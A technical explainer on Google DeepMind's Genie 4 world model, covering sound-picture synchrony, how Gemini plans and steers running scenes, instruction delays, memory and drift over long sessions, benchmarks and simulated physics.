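| **2 frames (83 ms)** | Noticeable, but acceptable | Not noticeable |
| **3 frames (125 ms)** | Unacceptable | At the threshold for noticing |
| **5 frames (208 ms)** | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

A live system therefore has some room for error, mostly for sound that comes late. If Genie 4 chose each piece of sound using only frames it had already drawn, the sound would lag the picture by about one frame, and few people would notice. Sound that runs two frames ahead of the picture is a worse fault.

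The thresholds come from television, and a fast saxophone solo needs tighter timing. At 120 beats a minute with four notes to a beat, each note lasts 125 milliseconds. If the sound were that late, which is barely noticeable by the ITU's standard, viewers would hear each note while seeing the fingering for the next. A saxophonist watching in close-up might well object, but the swaying and breathing matter more to most other people and to anyone watching from across the lake.

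These figures concern the gap between sound and picture, which is separate from the delay after a key press. If the user makes a character step onto dry leaves, the sight of the foot landing and the sound of the crunch can both arrive 300 milliseconds after the key press. The world then feels sluggish, even though sound and picture are synchronized.

### Characters that answer

According to the model page, characters "can speak directly with you". API users have to type their side of the conversation because the API doesn't accept live sound.

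It is less clear who writes the character's lines. A user can presumably put them in a live prompt, for example by having the saxophonist say that the lake is cold. Published generators such as Ovi work this way. Ovi's users mark the words to be spoken in their description, and the model produces the voice and lip movements. But if the user asks the saxophonist how long he has been out there, something other than the user has to compose the reply.

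Gemini is the most likely source of the dialogue. The model page says it interprets prompts and makes plans behind the scenes, and Qi's reported remark about context also suggests this. At the launch briefing, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, Google research director Tejas Kulkarni described hybrid world models in which Gemini writes text and code and Genie turns them into a simulation as they arrive. But he was describing what would become more common in future, and did not explain how dialogue gets into Genie 4 today. A world model trained on video with speech can also produce speech on its own. That may be enough for murmuring on a station platform, where nobody expects to follow the words, but not for a sensible answer to a question.

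The delay is likely to be obvious. In a 2009 comparison of ten languages, Stivers and colleagues found that people typically begin answering a question after about 0.2 seconds. If replies take one to two seconds, like other typed changes, a Genie 4 character would take five to ten times as long as a person to answer, and the user also has to type the question. The session limit restricts conversation further. At an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute, a character who talked for the full two minutes without pausing would say about 300 words.

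Google's page does not list the available languages or voices. Developers can supply text and reference images but no recordings, so they can only describe a character's voice in words. A saxophonist with a soft, hoarse voice in one session may have a tenor voice in the next. In scenes with several people, Genie 4 must also match each voice to the right mouth.

### Measuring the match

Researchers commonly use two automatic tests for synchrony, but neither would suit the saxophonist very well. SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman published in 2016, compares short stretches of speech with mouth movements. It can detect an offset of one frame, or 40 milliseconds in the 25-frames-per-second video it uses, but it needs a talking face.

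Synchformer, a more recent network, covers general sounds such as barking dogs and bouncing balls. It sorts clips into 21 possible offsets, from two seconds early to two seconds late, in steps of 0.2 seconds. Each step is larger than the ITU's threshold for noticing late sound. By this measure, the largest version of MMAudio had an average mismatch of 0.44 seconds on a standard collection of clips, better than the earlier systems in the comparison. That average may not be the typical error in its sound, because the detector makes mistakes and a clip of steady wind or running water has hardly anything to align. The score is useful for ranking systems, but it cannot show whether a viewer would notice a problem.

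On its Genie 4 model page, Google says only that "real-time audio accuracy" needs more research and improvement. That could refer to timing, wrong sounds, garbled speech or all three.

Developers could measure the timing themselves with a simpler scene, such as a blacksmith striking an anvil every two seconds. For each blow, they would note the video frame in which the hammer lands and the audio sample at which the clang begins. A 20-second session would give ten blows and cost about $2. Thirty sessions would give 300 blows for about $60, enough to show whether the sound tends to run early or late and whether the gap grows during a session.

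## A kitchen fire in steps: how Gemini steers a running scene

A kitchen fire unfolds in steps, each causing the next: a pan catches fire on the stove, smoke collects under the ceiling, a sprinkler opens, and the people in the room shout or run for the door. A world model that draws a new frame every 42 milliseconds has to keep these events in order over hundreds of frames.

The kitchen fire is an illustration, not one of the demonstrations on Google DeepMind's model page. The page's examples of "plausible cause-and-effect sequences" include a robot arm that drips liquid into a lab plate and triggers tiny electric sparks. Another description, two short lines long, places an audience member in the Royal Opera House just after a show. It doesn't mention applause, coats or a queue for the exits. Unless the user typed further prompts that the page doesn't show, Genie 4 or Gemini had to supply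 whatever happened next.

### Why predicting the next frame may not be enough

A perfect next-frame predictor would also get long sequences right, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its frames, each given the ones before. But real networks make errors, and an error that hardly matters in one frame can ruin a slow event.

Suppose a sprinkler in this kind of kitchen opens 20 seconds after the flames appear, on average. That is 480 frames, so the network should give the opening a chance of roughly 1 in 480 in each frame. If it gives 1 in 5,000 instead, it is off by only 0.2 percentage points per frame, a tiny part of the total error that training tries to reduce. Over a minute, or 1,440 frames, the chances that the sprinkler never opens are very different:

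$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{480}\right)^{1440} \approx 0.05, \qquad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1440} \approx 0.75$$

In three sessions out of four, the second network would show a pan that burns unchanged for the whole minute, though every frame could still look convincing.

The cause of an event may also be invisible. Sprinklers respond to heat, not smoke, and the temperature under the ceiling doesn't appear in any frame. A common type has a glass bulb that bursts at about 68 °C, and each sprinkler opens separately. Films often show a little smoke setting off all the sprinklers at once, so a model trained on films might show the same thing. The fire also goes out of view if the user walks into the dining room, and once the window of recent frames no longer includes the flames, the guests there may carry on eating.

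Language models learn from text such as fire-safety manuals, which explain much of this, so Gemini could supply a sensible order of events. It might even correct the example, since water from a sprinkler could make burning oil flare up.

### Who does what

Google divides the work among at least three models. Gemini Omni, its video generator, grounds the world's appearance and behaviour. In the kitchen, that would include the colour of the flames and the way smoke spreads along the ceiling. Google doesn't explain how Omni does this. It could have provided training examples, for instance, or it could run alongside Genie 4 during the session.

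The planner is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model designed to be cheap to run. Gemini constantly watches the scene, breaks goals into steps and reviews new frames to "verify that each step succeeded", according to Google's launch post, quoted in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026). It revises the plan when the world changes or the user intervenes. The quoted passage names only "Gemini", but *拉爆游戏引擎*, an analysis by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, identifies the planner as 3.8 Flash. Deutscher describes Flash's job slightly differently, as keeping individual frames consistent with one another. A planner could help by noticing when something has gone missing, but it would have to be extremely fast to check all 24 frames a second.

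Genie 4 renders the scene. Gemini changes only the current text, $c_t$, and has no direct control over the pixels.

Google has described how the steps are sent only for its robot experiment, in which a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans them and sends them as text captions. Flash probably sends its steps the same way. 雷峰网 notes that Google hasn't disclosed how the captions enter Genie 4's network. The model page also has no comparison with the planner switched off, so outsiders can't tell how much of a scene's coherence is due to Gemini.

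### One pass through the loop

Google hasn't published a log of the loop at work, so the wording and times in this example are invented. A user in a restaurant kitchen types that a pan catches fire and the emergency takes its course. Flash turns this into four steps: flames rise from the pan, smoke gathers under the ceiling, the sprinkler above the stove opens, and the cook and guests leave. It sends the first step to Genie 4, which adds the text to its input and draws flames over the next frames, starting from the pan already in view. Flash then checks the new frames. If it finds flames, it sends the smoke step. If the pan is only steaming, Flash can wait a little or reword the first step and resend it.

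Twenty seconds in, with the smoke thickening, the user types that the cook throws a damp cloth over the pan. The plan didn't allow for this, so Flash has to check what the cloth did before sending the sprinkler step. If the flames are gone, it has to cancel the sprinkler and give the people something else to do. For example, the cook could open a window while a guest looks round the door. If the cloth catches fire, the sprinkler stays in the plan.

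Google says Gemini interprets prompts, so the sentence about the cloth may go through Flash before it reaches Genie 4. It could also go to both at once. That would be faster, but Genie 4 would briefly have both the user's new instruction and Flash's old one.

An image may not show whether a step has worked. In 雷峰网's example of a robot arm with a pipette, a picture of the pipette above the right hole in the plate doesn't prove that any liquid went in. In the kitchen, the cloth may hide the flames without putting them out. 雷峰网 suggests that a planner could label each step as under way, done, failed or awaiting confirmation, and look for more evidence before moving on. Here, Flash could wait for the smoke to thin. Google hasn't said whether Flash does anything like this. The launch post's passage on checking mentions frames but not sound, and frames alone couldn't confirm that a smoke alarm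 was beeping behind the camera.

The check is also partly circular. The caption specifies water, Genie 4 draws water because of the caption, and Gemini marks the step as done because it sees water. This catches cases where Genie 4 didn't follow an instruction, but it doesn't establish that the heat of this fire would have opened the sprinkler. That is acceptable for a film scene, but 雷峰网 warns that in robot training, such a self-confirming loop could teach an agent that a badly aimed movement succeeds.

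### From single events to plans

Genie 3 already let users change a running world by typing text. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* gives the example of adding a waterfall to a cliffside scene. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a conference talk, presents such events as a way to explore counterfactuals, or what would have happened under other conditions. But to get a kitchen fire, the user had to plan the sequence and type the flames, then the smoke, then the sprinkler, each at the right moment. When Google had its agent SIMA pursue goals in Genie 3's worlds, the model had no information about those goals and only simulated the results of SIMA's actions.

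Some launch coverage therefore overstates the change. The TechCrunch report excerpted by Slashdot counts new weather and added objects among Genie 4's advances, but Genie 3 had both. 智东西's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026) is more accurate in listing multi-step reasoning and scene control by Gemini, along with sound and live dialogue. People can now compare the two approaches, since the November update also brought real-time events to Genie 3 in Project Genie, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026).

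This pairing, with Gemini as the writer and Genie as the simulator, is what Tejas Kulkarni means by a hybrid world model. He added that Genie simulates reality "at different levels of abstraction". He didn't spell out the levels in the quoted remark, but he may have meant the difference between a sentence like "The restaurant empties", which covers half a minute and a dozen people, and one like "The cook lets go of the handle", which covers a second and one hand. Gemini can write either kind, and Genie has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out.

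This departs from how Google used to describe the Genie models. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter says that Genie simulates things like spilled water and rain "end to end, with no game engine running in the background". In a hybrid, part of what happens comes from outside the world model.

Kulkarni also mentioned code, which could keep exact records. Imagine a short program that starts the air under the ceiling at 20 °C and adds 2 °C for every second the pan burns:

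$$T(t) = 20 + 2t$$

The temperature in the program reaches 68 °C after 24 seconds, and the program then sends Genie a caption describing the sprinkler opening. If the cook smothers the fire after 20 seconds, the temperature has only reached 60 °C and the sprinkler stays shut. The result is the same whether or not the user is looking at the stove, and the sprinkler no longer depends on a tiny chance of opening in every frame.

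A program like this is a small piece of a game engine, and it would have to keep matching the picture. 雷峰网 gives the example of an event log that lists a door as closed while the world model redraws it open. The system then needs a rule to decide which is wrong. So far, Google's published demonstrations of Genie 4 involve text, not code.

### Agent designs older than language models

The Decoder headlined its launch report with the claim that Genie 4 updates agent designs that predate large language models. A summary of the article on gen-ai.news, *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), traces the idea to decades of research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. The summary doesn't name particular designs, but two well-known ones fit the description.

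Around 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, in which an agent learns a model of its environment from experience and practises in that model between real steps. *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, applied a similar idea to pictures. One network compressed each frame, another predicted the next compressed frame, and a small controller chose the actions. In an environment based on the game *Doom*, the controller learned to dodge fireballs by training only on predicted frames, and then dodged them in the actual game.

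In both designs, as in Genie 4, the world model predicts what comes next. Sutton's agent and Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could only choose their own actions, and the world model determined the result, whereas Gemini can specify the result directly by ordering the sprinkler to open.

The planning loop is more like that of an even older machine, Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey used a program called STRIPS to work out a sequence of actions, and another called PLANEX to carry them out and keep checking which part of the plan still applied. PLANEX could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary, much as Flash should skip the sprinkler after the cloth has put out the fire. But Shakey had to push real boxes and couldn't use a caption to move one that got stuck.

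### Instructions that arrive too late

Gemini needs time to process frames, reason about them and write an instruction. If Genie 4 waited for it, one second of planning would freeze the picture for 24 frames. The two therefore have to work in parallel, so every instruction is based on frames that are already out of date.

雷峰网 illustrates the problem with a motorbike approaching a red light. The following numbers are assumptions, not measurements. The bike is travelling at 50 km/h, or $v = 13.9$ metres a second, and in the frame on which Gemini bases its decision it is 40 metres from the stop line. It can brake at $b = 6$ metres per second squared. If $L$ is the delay between that frame and the first frame of braking, the bike needs

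$$d = vL + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 13.9L + 16.1 \text{ metres}$$

to stop.

| Assumed delay | Frames drawn meanwhile | Distance covered before braking | Where the bike stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 second** | 24 | 13.9 m | 10.0 m before the line |
| **2 seconds** | 48 | 27.8 m | 3.9 m past the line |
| **3 seconds** | 72 | 41.7 m | 17.7 m past the line |

The longest delay that still works is about 1.7 seconds. A typed change reportedly takes one to two seconds, so it may or may not take effect in time, and it's unclear whether that figure includes any planning by Flash. With a delay of three seconds, the bike has already crossed the line when the order to brake takes effect. Braking then leaves the bike stopped in the junction, which is worse than if Gemini had sent nothing.

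Genie 4 could stop the bike instantly at the line, without a realistic braking distance. The instruction would then arrive in time, but the motion would look wrong.

雷峰网 proposes labeling each instruction with the time of the observation it's based on and the conditions under which it applies, so that the system can discard stale ones. Wording an instruction as a condition also helps. "Stop at the line if the light is red" can be sent well in advance and leaves the timing to Genie 4, which works on every frame, whereas "brake now" is useless two seconds later. Some actions also can't stop halfway. A cook carrying a hot pan should put it down before opening the window, even if the new instruction mentions only the window. Google hasn't published how it schedules any of this.

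Robotics researchers face the same mismatch and have published some solutions. *Genie Envisioner* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the robot maker AgiBot that is unrelated to Google's model despite the shared name. Its video model runs at 5 hertz, or one update every 200 milliseconds, and its action model runs at 30 hertz, so the action model takes six steps per video update. A planner that needed one to two seconds for each instruction would take five to ten times as long as the video model does for each update.

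How much the delay matters depends on the scene. A two-second delay would go unnoticed in a kitchen sprinkler but would be obvious in a goalkeeper's dive.

### Live prompts in use

The uses people have described so far are mostly in film. At the launch briefing, Diego Rivas said real-time changes were valuable mainly because they keep creators in the flow while they sketch ideas and storyboards, as 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出Genie 4* (2026) reports. Google's trusted testers had suggested using it for film prototypes. 智东西 found developers on X who compared Genie 4 to being on a film set, where they could record take after take and adjust the camera, lighting, sound and acting as they went. These are first impressions from October, when few people had access.

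Reports on the 18 November subscriber release, such as AlternativeTo's, describe the feature more than how people have used it. The clearest account of how it fails still comes from Google, which warns on its model page that drift becomes more noticeable "after multiple complex prompt edits".

One possible reason is that the text guiding the model still includes old instructions. After a fire has started and gone out, that text may describe both events, and a network that gives too much weight to the first could light the pan again. Each edit also gives the model another opportunity to change something the user didn't mention. If, to use a made-up figure, a red kettle on the shelf had a 95% chance of surviving each edit, its chance of surviving six would be $0.95^6$, or about 74%. Real errors may cluster in the more demanding edits.

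Gemini's captions may also count as edits. The kitchen fire has four planned steps, which together with two prompts from the user makes six changes in under a minute. A more detailed plan gives better control over what causes what, and Deutscher reports that using more prompts and making them more precise improved the rendering in the robot experiment. But if each caption also disturbs the scene a little, a plan can become too detailed. Google has published no figures on when that happens.

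## Looking away and back: how long a world stays the same

The red kettle may also change without any edit, just because the user looked away from it. Suppose someone stands in a generated square facing a brick clock tower with four windows, turns to watch a fountain, and turns back half a minute later. Unlike a game engine, which keeps a record of the tower, Genie 4 has to generate the tower again, and the new version may have five windows or no clock.

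*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hypothetical castle that gains an extra tower in this way. A film-maker trying out a shot could work around the change, but it is much more awkward for a game designer, whose players need to find the same castle when they return.

How well a world holds up depends on its session length, its visual memory and its drift, and these can differ greatly. GameNGen, the neural imitation of *Doom*, ran for minutes without the picture breaking down, but its network received only about three seconds of past frames. When a player returned to a room after longer than that, the network had to rely on what it had learned about *Doom*'s levels in training. That can work for a game whose levels never change, but training can't teach a model the layout of a place it generated a minute ago.

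The user in the square can tell forgetting from drift by how the tower changes. If a window slowly slides towards the clock while they watch, the tower is drifting. If the tower looks different after a long absence, the model has probably forgotten it. The two can also combine. A user who glances back every 20 seconds may keep the tower in the model's memory for the whole session, but the model then copies each new tower from the previous copy, so the tower can still drift.

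### Two minutes, one minute or three

The Verge reported a figure of two minutes for Genie 4 at launch, but summaries of its report disagree about what the figure measures. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge as saying that Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for two minutes, compared with one for the trial version of Genie 3. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), based on the same report, gives two minutes as the maximum length of an experience.

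The doubling makes sense only for session length. The trial version was Project Genie, which then had a 60-second limit. Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration and goes live* still gave that limit in May 2026. A session that ends at 60 seconds doesn't show how the world would have looked at 90. The comparison is also out of date, because Genie 3's limit is now three minutes, as overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) confirms.

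Google linked the old limit to the cost of generating worlds in real time, with dedicated hardware for each session, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*. The limit also kept users from seeing the worst of the drift. Stephen Totilo of the newsletter Game File attended Google DeepMind's talk at the 2026 Game Developers Conference and reported that Genie 3's worlds ran smoothly for the first minute and then essentially fell apart, according to TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits*. Google had claimed at launch that the worlds would run for several minutes before showing visible faults, according to Engadget.

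Genie 4's API has a 120-second limit, but 凤凰网 reports that Google's developer documentation says the picture is most coherent, and objects most persistent, in the first 45 to 90 seconds. In December 2026, Google DeepMind's model page still listed "around a minute of continuous interaction" among the limitations. The simplest explanation is that Google expects a world to look good for about a minute and ends the session at two. Google hasn't confirmed this, and the page may instead describe a shorter limit for subscribers.

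| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Session length** | "A few minutes" as announced; 60 seconds in Project Genie at first, now three minutes | 120 seconds in the API; "around a minute" on the model page |
| **Visual memory** | Up to a minute | No figure on the model page |
| **Visible drift** | After several minutes, by Google's account at launch; after about one, by Totilo's | Best coherence in the first 45 to 90 seconds |

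The table doesn't include the length of Genie 4's visual memory, the figure that matters most for the clock tower. If Genie 4 has kept Genie 3's visual memory of up to a minute, the tower should look the same when the user turns back after watching the fountain for half a minute. If the memory lasts only ten seconds, the tower would probably look different, even with plenty of time left in the session.

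### Why small errors grow

During ordinary training, a world model practises on recorded video. It receives real frames and predicts the next one. In a live session, it receives frames it has generated itself. Leaving out sound, actions and text, and marking generated frames with a hat, the two situations are

$$\text{training: } \hat x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t}) \qquad\quad \text{live: } \hat x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \hat x_{\le t})$$

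Suppose the network draws a window of the clock tower slightly too far to the right. In training, the next prediction starts from a real frame, where the window is in the correct place. In a live session, the next prediction builds on the frame with the misplaced window, and the network was not trained on past frames that contain its own mistakes. It may keep the window in the wrong place, or keep moving it to the right as if the error were the start of a movement.

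A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $e_t$ be the window's distance from its proper place at frame $t$. Each new frame adds a small error $\delta$ and multiplies the old one by a factor $\lambda$:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \delta$$

The network partly corrects old errors if $\lambda$ is below 1 and amplifies them if it is above 1. The following figures assume that each frame pushes the window one hundredth of a pixel to the right, far too little for anyone to see.

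| Factor $\lambda$ | After one minute (1,440 frames) | After two minutes (2,880 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.999** | 7.6 pixels | 9.4 pixels |
| **1** | 14.4 pixels | 28.8 pixels |
| **1.001** | 32.2 pixels | 167.9 pixels |

The top and bottom rows differ by 0.2 percentage points, but after two minutes the window has barely shifted in one and has crossed an eighth of the picture in the other. The size of each error matters less than whether the network tends to undo it. Errors in random directions would do much less harm because they partly cancel out. With $\lambda = 1$, the window would then typically end up about half a pixel from its place.

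Real networks can get worse much faster than this. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski et al., 2024), the paper on GameNGen, shows a sequence in which the player stands still. Without a countermeasure, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second.

### The cost of a long past

A longer visual memory takes more computation. Suppose Genie 4's network used 240 tokens per frame, the number Google bills for, and compared every token of a new frame with every token of the past. Two minutes of video contain 2,880 frames, so the last frame would need

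$$240 \times (2{,}880 \times 240) \approx 166 \text{ million}$$

comparisons in each layer of the network. One second into the session, the figure would be about 1.4 million. The deadline of 42 milliseconds is the same for both frames, so the computers would have to be fast enough for the last one from the start.

With a rolling window, the work per frame stops growing once the window is full. If the window covered ten seconds, every later frame would need about 14 million comparisons. But the frames showing the tower would leave the window after the user had watched the fountain for ten seconds. Developers can reduce this loss by compressing older frames more heavily than recent ones, which may preserve the tower's shape and colour but not the number on its door.

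The opening description is a different kind of memory, because it stays in the input for the whole session. If the user asked for "a brick clock tower with four windows", Genie 4 can draw another one after every frame showing the first has left the input. The new tower will probably have four windows, but not the same crack in the wall or the same ivy. This may be one reason some of Google's demonstration prompts are so long. The prompt for the railway station specifies a single inspector in a dark navy uniform, so a user who turns away from him might find an inspector in the same uniform on turning back.

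### Training on flawed frames

*Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, sorts remedies for the problems of long sessions into methods that store a memory, methods that reconstruct the scene in 3D, and methods that train the network to handle imperfect input. The training methods mainly counter drift.

GameNGen used the simplest of them. Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the past frames during training and gave the network the amount of noise as an input. The network learned to produce a clean frame from slightly damaged past frames, which in the simple model above means lowering $\lambda$ below 1. With this training, the picture stayed sharp in the sequence with the motionless player. However, random noise doesn't look much like a window that has slid to the right, so the training prepares a network for only some of its own mistakes.

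In *Self Forcing*, Huang and colleagues (2025) have the network generate whole clips from its own earlier output during training, as it will in use, so it trains on the mistakes it actually makes. Training then compares the finished clips with the kind of video the network should produce, which penalises early errors that spoil later frames. This takes more computation per clip than predicting frames from a recording. The team kept the computation manageable by starting from a trained video generator, using only a few steps to produce each frame and limiting how far back through the clip they calculated corrections.

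The team tested Self Forcing in one version that generates video in short chunks and another that generates it frame by frame. Errors have more chances to build up in the frame-by-frame version, and networks trained with older methods lost several points on VBench, a standard set of video quality tests, when they switched from chunks to single frames. Self Forcing's score hardly changed, at 84.31 for chunks and 84.26 for single frames. The faster version ran at 17 frames a second on one graphics processor.

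Those clips were five seconds long, and the quality fell when the model ran well beyond that. Cui and colleagues extended the idea later in 2025 in *Self-Forcing++*, which produced videos of up to four minutes and 15 seconds. That is longer than any session in Project Genie, but no user was steering. A user who walks around keeps calling for views the model hasn't drawn before, which makes it harder to keep the picture sharp. Neither method gives the network a longer memory, so it could draw a sharp square for four minutes and still put a different tower in it every time the user turned round.

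### Storing what the user has seen

A model can remember the tower for longer if it saves some old frames outside its window and fetches them when they become relevant. WorldMem (Xiao et al., 2025) does this in Minecraft. It stores frames with the time and the camera's position and direction. When the player turns, it finds the stored frames that overlap most with the new view and gives a handful to the network. For the clock tower, it could skip hundreds of frames of the fountain and fetch two or three from before the user turned away.

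In one demonstration, a player placed a pumpkin lantern in the snow, wandered off and looked back later. The lantern was still there, and the snow around it had melted. The system also stores the time because pasting in the old frame would show the snow untouched. A stored frame could also undo a live prompt. If the user sets the tower on fire while facing the fountain, the stored frame shows the tower without flames, and the network has to combine it with the newer text.

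Retrieval also preserves any mistakes in the saved frame. It works best for early frames, which have drifted little, and it depends on knowing where the camera was. Minecraft supplies that position. Genie 4's worlds have no coordinates, so a similar system would have to estimate the camera's path from the user's key presses or from the video.

Other researchers build an explicit 3D memory. In *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025), Wu and colleagues estimate the depth of each frame and merge the frames into a cloud of points in space. When the camera returns to the tower, a program draws these points from the new angle as a rough guide, which the video model turns into a finished picture. The cloud contains only the static parts of the scene, because otherwise a passer-by who had stood briefly in front of the tower would remain there permanently.

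A 3D memory can also serve as an index to stored frames. *Memory Forcing*, another paper from 2025, uses a 3D reconstruction to find the earlier frames that showed the surfaces now in view. In Minecraft, this made retrieval 7.3 times faster than WorldMem's method and reduced the number of stored frames by 98.2%, mostly because a player who stays in one place keeps producing frames that show nothing new.

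The weakness of a reconstruction is that its errors persist. If the system misjudges the depth of an archway, the user may find a solid wall there for the rest of the session. Doors, water and crowds also don't fit easily into a static cloud. These problems help explain why Google presented Genie 3's lack of a stored scene as an advantage. Genie 4 doesn't build lasting 3D objects either. It could still save and retrieve old frames, but Google hasn't said whether it does.

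Part of the problem is the training data. People who film a walk through a town seldom turn round to film the same tower again, so a network can predict most videos well without remembering much. *Sekai2* (2026), which presents a collection of real-world footage, reports that Infinite-World's developers gave their model extra training on videos with many return visits to make up for this shortage. For the same purpose, *Sekai2* includes a set of panoramic recordings with loops and places that the camera passes more than once.

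Panoramas can also help keep a world consistent during a session. With the November update, Google let users start a Genie 3 world from a 360-degree image, according to overfeed.news. That image already includes the view behind the user, so if the model keeps it available, a user who turns on the spot should see the same tower each time. The benefit shrinks as the user walks away, because the panorama shows the square from only one point and doesn't show the back of the tower.

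### Measuring a return visit

Researchers can score a return visit by comparing the tower before and after, and the cleanest way is to use an existing game as the reference. For a 2025 benchmark called LoopNav, Lian and colleagues recorded about 250 hours of Minecraft in which the player goes from one place to another and back. The game keeps the tower in memory, so researchers can check a model's version of the return trip against the actual one. A world that Genie 4 has just generated has no such reference, so researchers can only compare the return visit with the model's first version of the tower.

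That comparison has to allow for changes that aren't errors. Suppose the user turns away by 180 degrees and back by 178. If the picture covers an angle of 90 degrees, the tower will be about 22 pixels from its old position, and a pixel-by-pixel score such as PSNR will be poor even if every brick is correct. Moving clouds will also lower the score. A tower that comes back in the right place with one window missing may score higher than in either case. A useful test therefore has to match the two viewpoints first, then separate what should have stayed the same from what was free to change.

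*WorldRoamBench* (2026) addresses the short length of most benchmarks for interactive world models, which use clips of only five to ten seconds. At 24 frames a second, that is at most 240 frames, a twelfth of a full Genie 4 session, so drift that takes a minute to become visible wouldn't show up. *WorldRoamBench* runs longer sessions and tests whether the model keeps following the controls, whether the picture stays stable, whether objects still behave physically (walls should block the camera, for instance) and whether the scene stays consistent with what the model showed before. A failure in one of these can affect the test of another. If the model stops turning as far as the user asked, the camera never gets back to the tower, and the memory test fails for a reason other than memory.

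The benchmark came out in June 2026, four months before Genie 4, so its original results can't include Genie 4. Researchers published at least eight other benchmarks for video world models that year. They include *WorldProbe* (2026), on how such models fail during long exploration, *StrideWorld* (2026), on whether scenes stay rigid as the user moves, and *SceneMemBench* (2026), on scene memory. With so many tests in use, a developer can pick the one that suits its model. The number of models in a ranking can also mislead. *WorldRoamBench* points out that two of the other benchmarks cover more than ten models partly because they include ordinary video generators, which users can't steer in the same way.

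Anyone with access to the API could run a basic version of the test on Genie 4. In each session, the camera would face the tower for ten seconds, the fountain for 10, 30, 60 or 90 seconds, and then the tower for another ten. Running twenty sessions for each of the four absences would cost about $544. Another 80 sessions of the same lengths, facing the tower throughout, would cost the same and show how much the tower drifts in full view. If the tower changed much more after an absence than under constant observation, memory would be the likely cause. If the extra change appeared between 30 and 60 seconds, that would show roughly how far back Genie 4's memory goes.

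### Genie 4 in use

虎嗅网 describes an early test clip on X that begins with a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. The user types prompts for a porcupine to walk past and for the mouse to grow wings and fly. The mouse takes off and lands on a coffee cup, while a row of porcupines passes behind the cups. 虎嗅网 was impressed that the scene stayed consistent through these changes, and through steering and switches between first and third person.

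The mouse in the clip remained recognisable through three edits, which is encouraging. The clip is weaker evidence about memory, because the porcupines pass behind a cup only for a moment and, in 虎嗅网's description, the table never leaves the view for long. The user also got several porcupines after asking for one, at least in 虎嗅网's translation. And people are more likely to post sessions that worked than ones that failed.

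The Decoder's launch article noted visible faults in longer sessions, according to a summary on gen-ai.news. Google says on its model page that long runs, moving around the scene and complex edits make drift more noticeable.

Moving around is harder to simulate than standing still because every step reveals something new. While a user stays in front of the tower, every frame gives the model a fresh copy of it. If the user then walks round the block, the model has to generate four streets, which fill its window, before showing the original tower again. A slow, forward-gliding camera makes a world look more consistent than it is, since whatever it passes never comes back into view. Google's prompt for an illustrated city specifies this kind of movement, though it also says the camera should be able to turn into side streets.

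Of Google's demonstrations, the antique salon is probably the most demanding test of whether a world stays the same. Its prompt calls for thousands of porcelain animals, filling the room from floor to ceiling and staying perfectly still, so any peacock that has changed places when the user looks back is a mistake. Most viewers would never notice such a mistake, but a player who had to find the one cat with a chipped ear would.

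## Colliding objects and crowds: physics and human motion

Unlike the salon with its still porcelain animals, most of Google's demonstrations contain things that flap, splash or walk, and Google presents their movement as a main advance over Genie 3. According to Gangwar, Google says Genie 4 can simulate aerodynamics and collisions, and can generate people who move naturally and respond to their surroundings. 智东西 reports that people move more naturally in Genie 4 than in Genie 3 from the same prompt.

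Google chose the launch clips, gave no error rates and, according to Popular AI, also shortened the footage.

### Satin, watermelon and a maple seed

One clip on Google DeepMind's model page shows a long ribbon of pink satin winding through a meadow and lifting in the wind. Satin bends easily but hardly stretches, so when part of the ribbon rises, it has to draw cloth from the neighbouring folds. An arch 20 centimetres high that spans one metre, for example, needs about 10 centimetres more cloth than a flat ribbon would. The highlights should also slide as the surface tilts, and the cloth should blow the same way as the grass. Few viewers would notice if the ribbon stretched by a tenth, though most would notice if it blew against the wind.

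The prompt for the watermelon on its plinth specifies droplets in the air "in crisp slow motion", and in the launch footage the melon bursts. Ignoring air resistance, a drop of juice released from rest falls 4.9 metres in its first second. In footage slowed down ten times, it falls only 4.9 centimetres in the first second on screen. Online video includes both normal-speed and slow-motion footage, often without a label. The network therefore has to infer from the look of a scene how fast time is passing, then apply the same rate to every drop.

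A falling maple seed would be a harder test of aerodynamics. It often spins more than ten times a second. At 15 turns a second, it makes five-eighths of a turn between two frames of 24-frame video, which looks the same as three-eighths of a turn the other way. Ordinary footage shows a blur or a seed that seems to spin backwards. A network could learn to draw a convincing seed from such footage without good evidence of its real spin, let alone of the swirl of air above the wing that slows its fall.

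Google's busiest demonstration is the Japanese railway station, where passengers stand, walk, board and wait with luggage beside a long red train. The model has to simulate dozens of people at once, and each should seem to have a destination.

### Computing a collision and predicting one

A physics engine, the part of a game engine that moves objects, stores each object's position $r$, velocity $v$ and mass $m$. At every step it adds up the forces $F$ on the object and calculates

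$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t + v_{t+1}\,\Delta t$$

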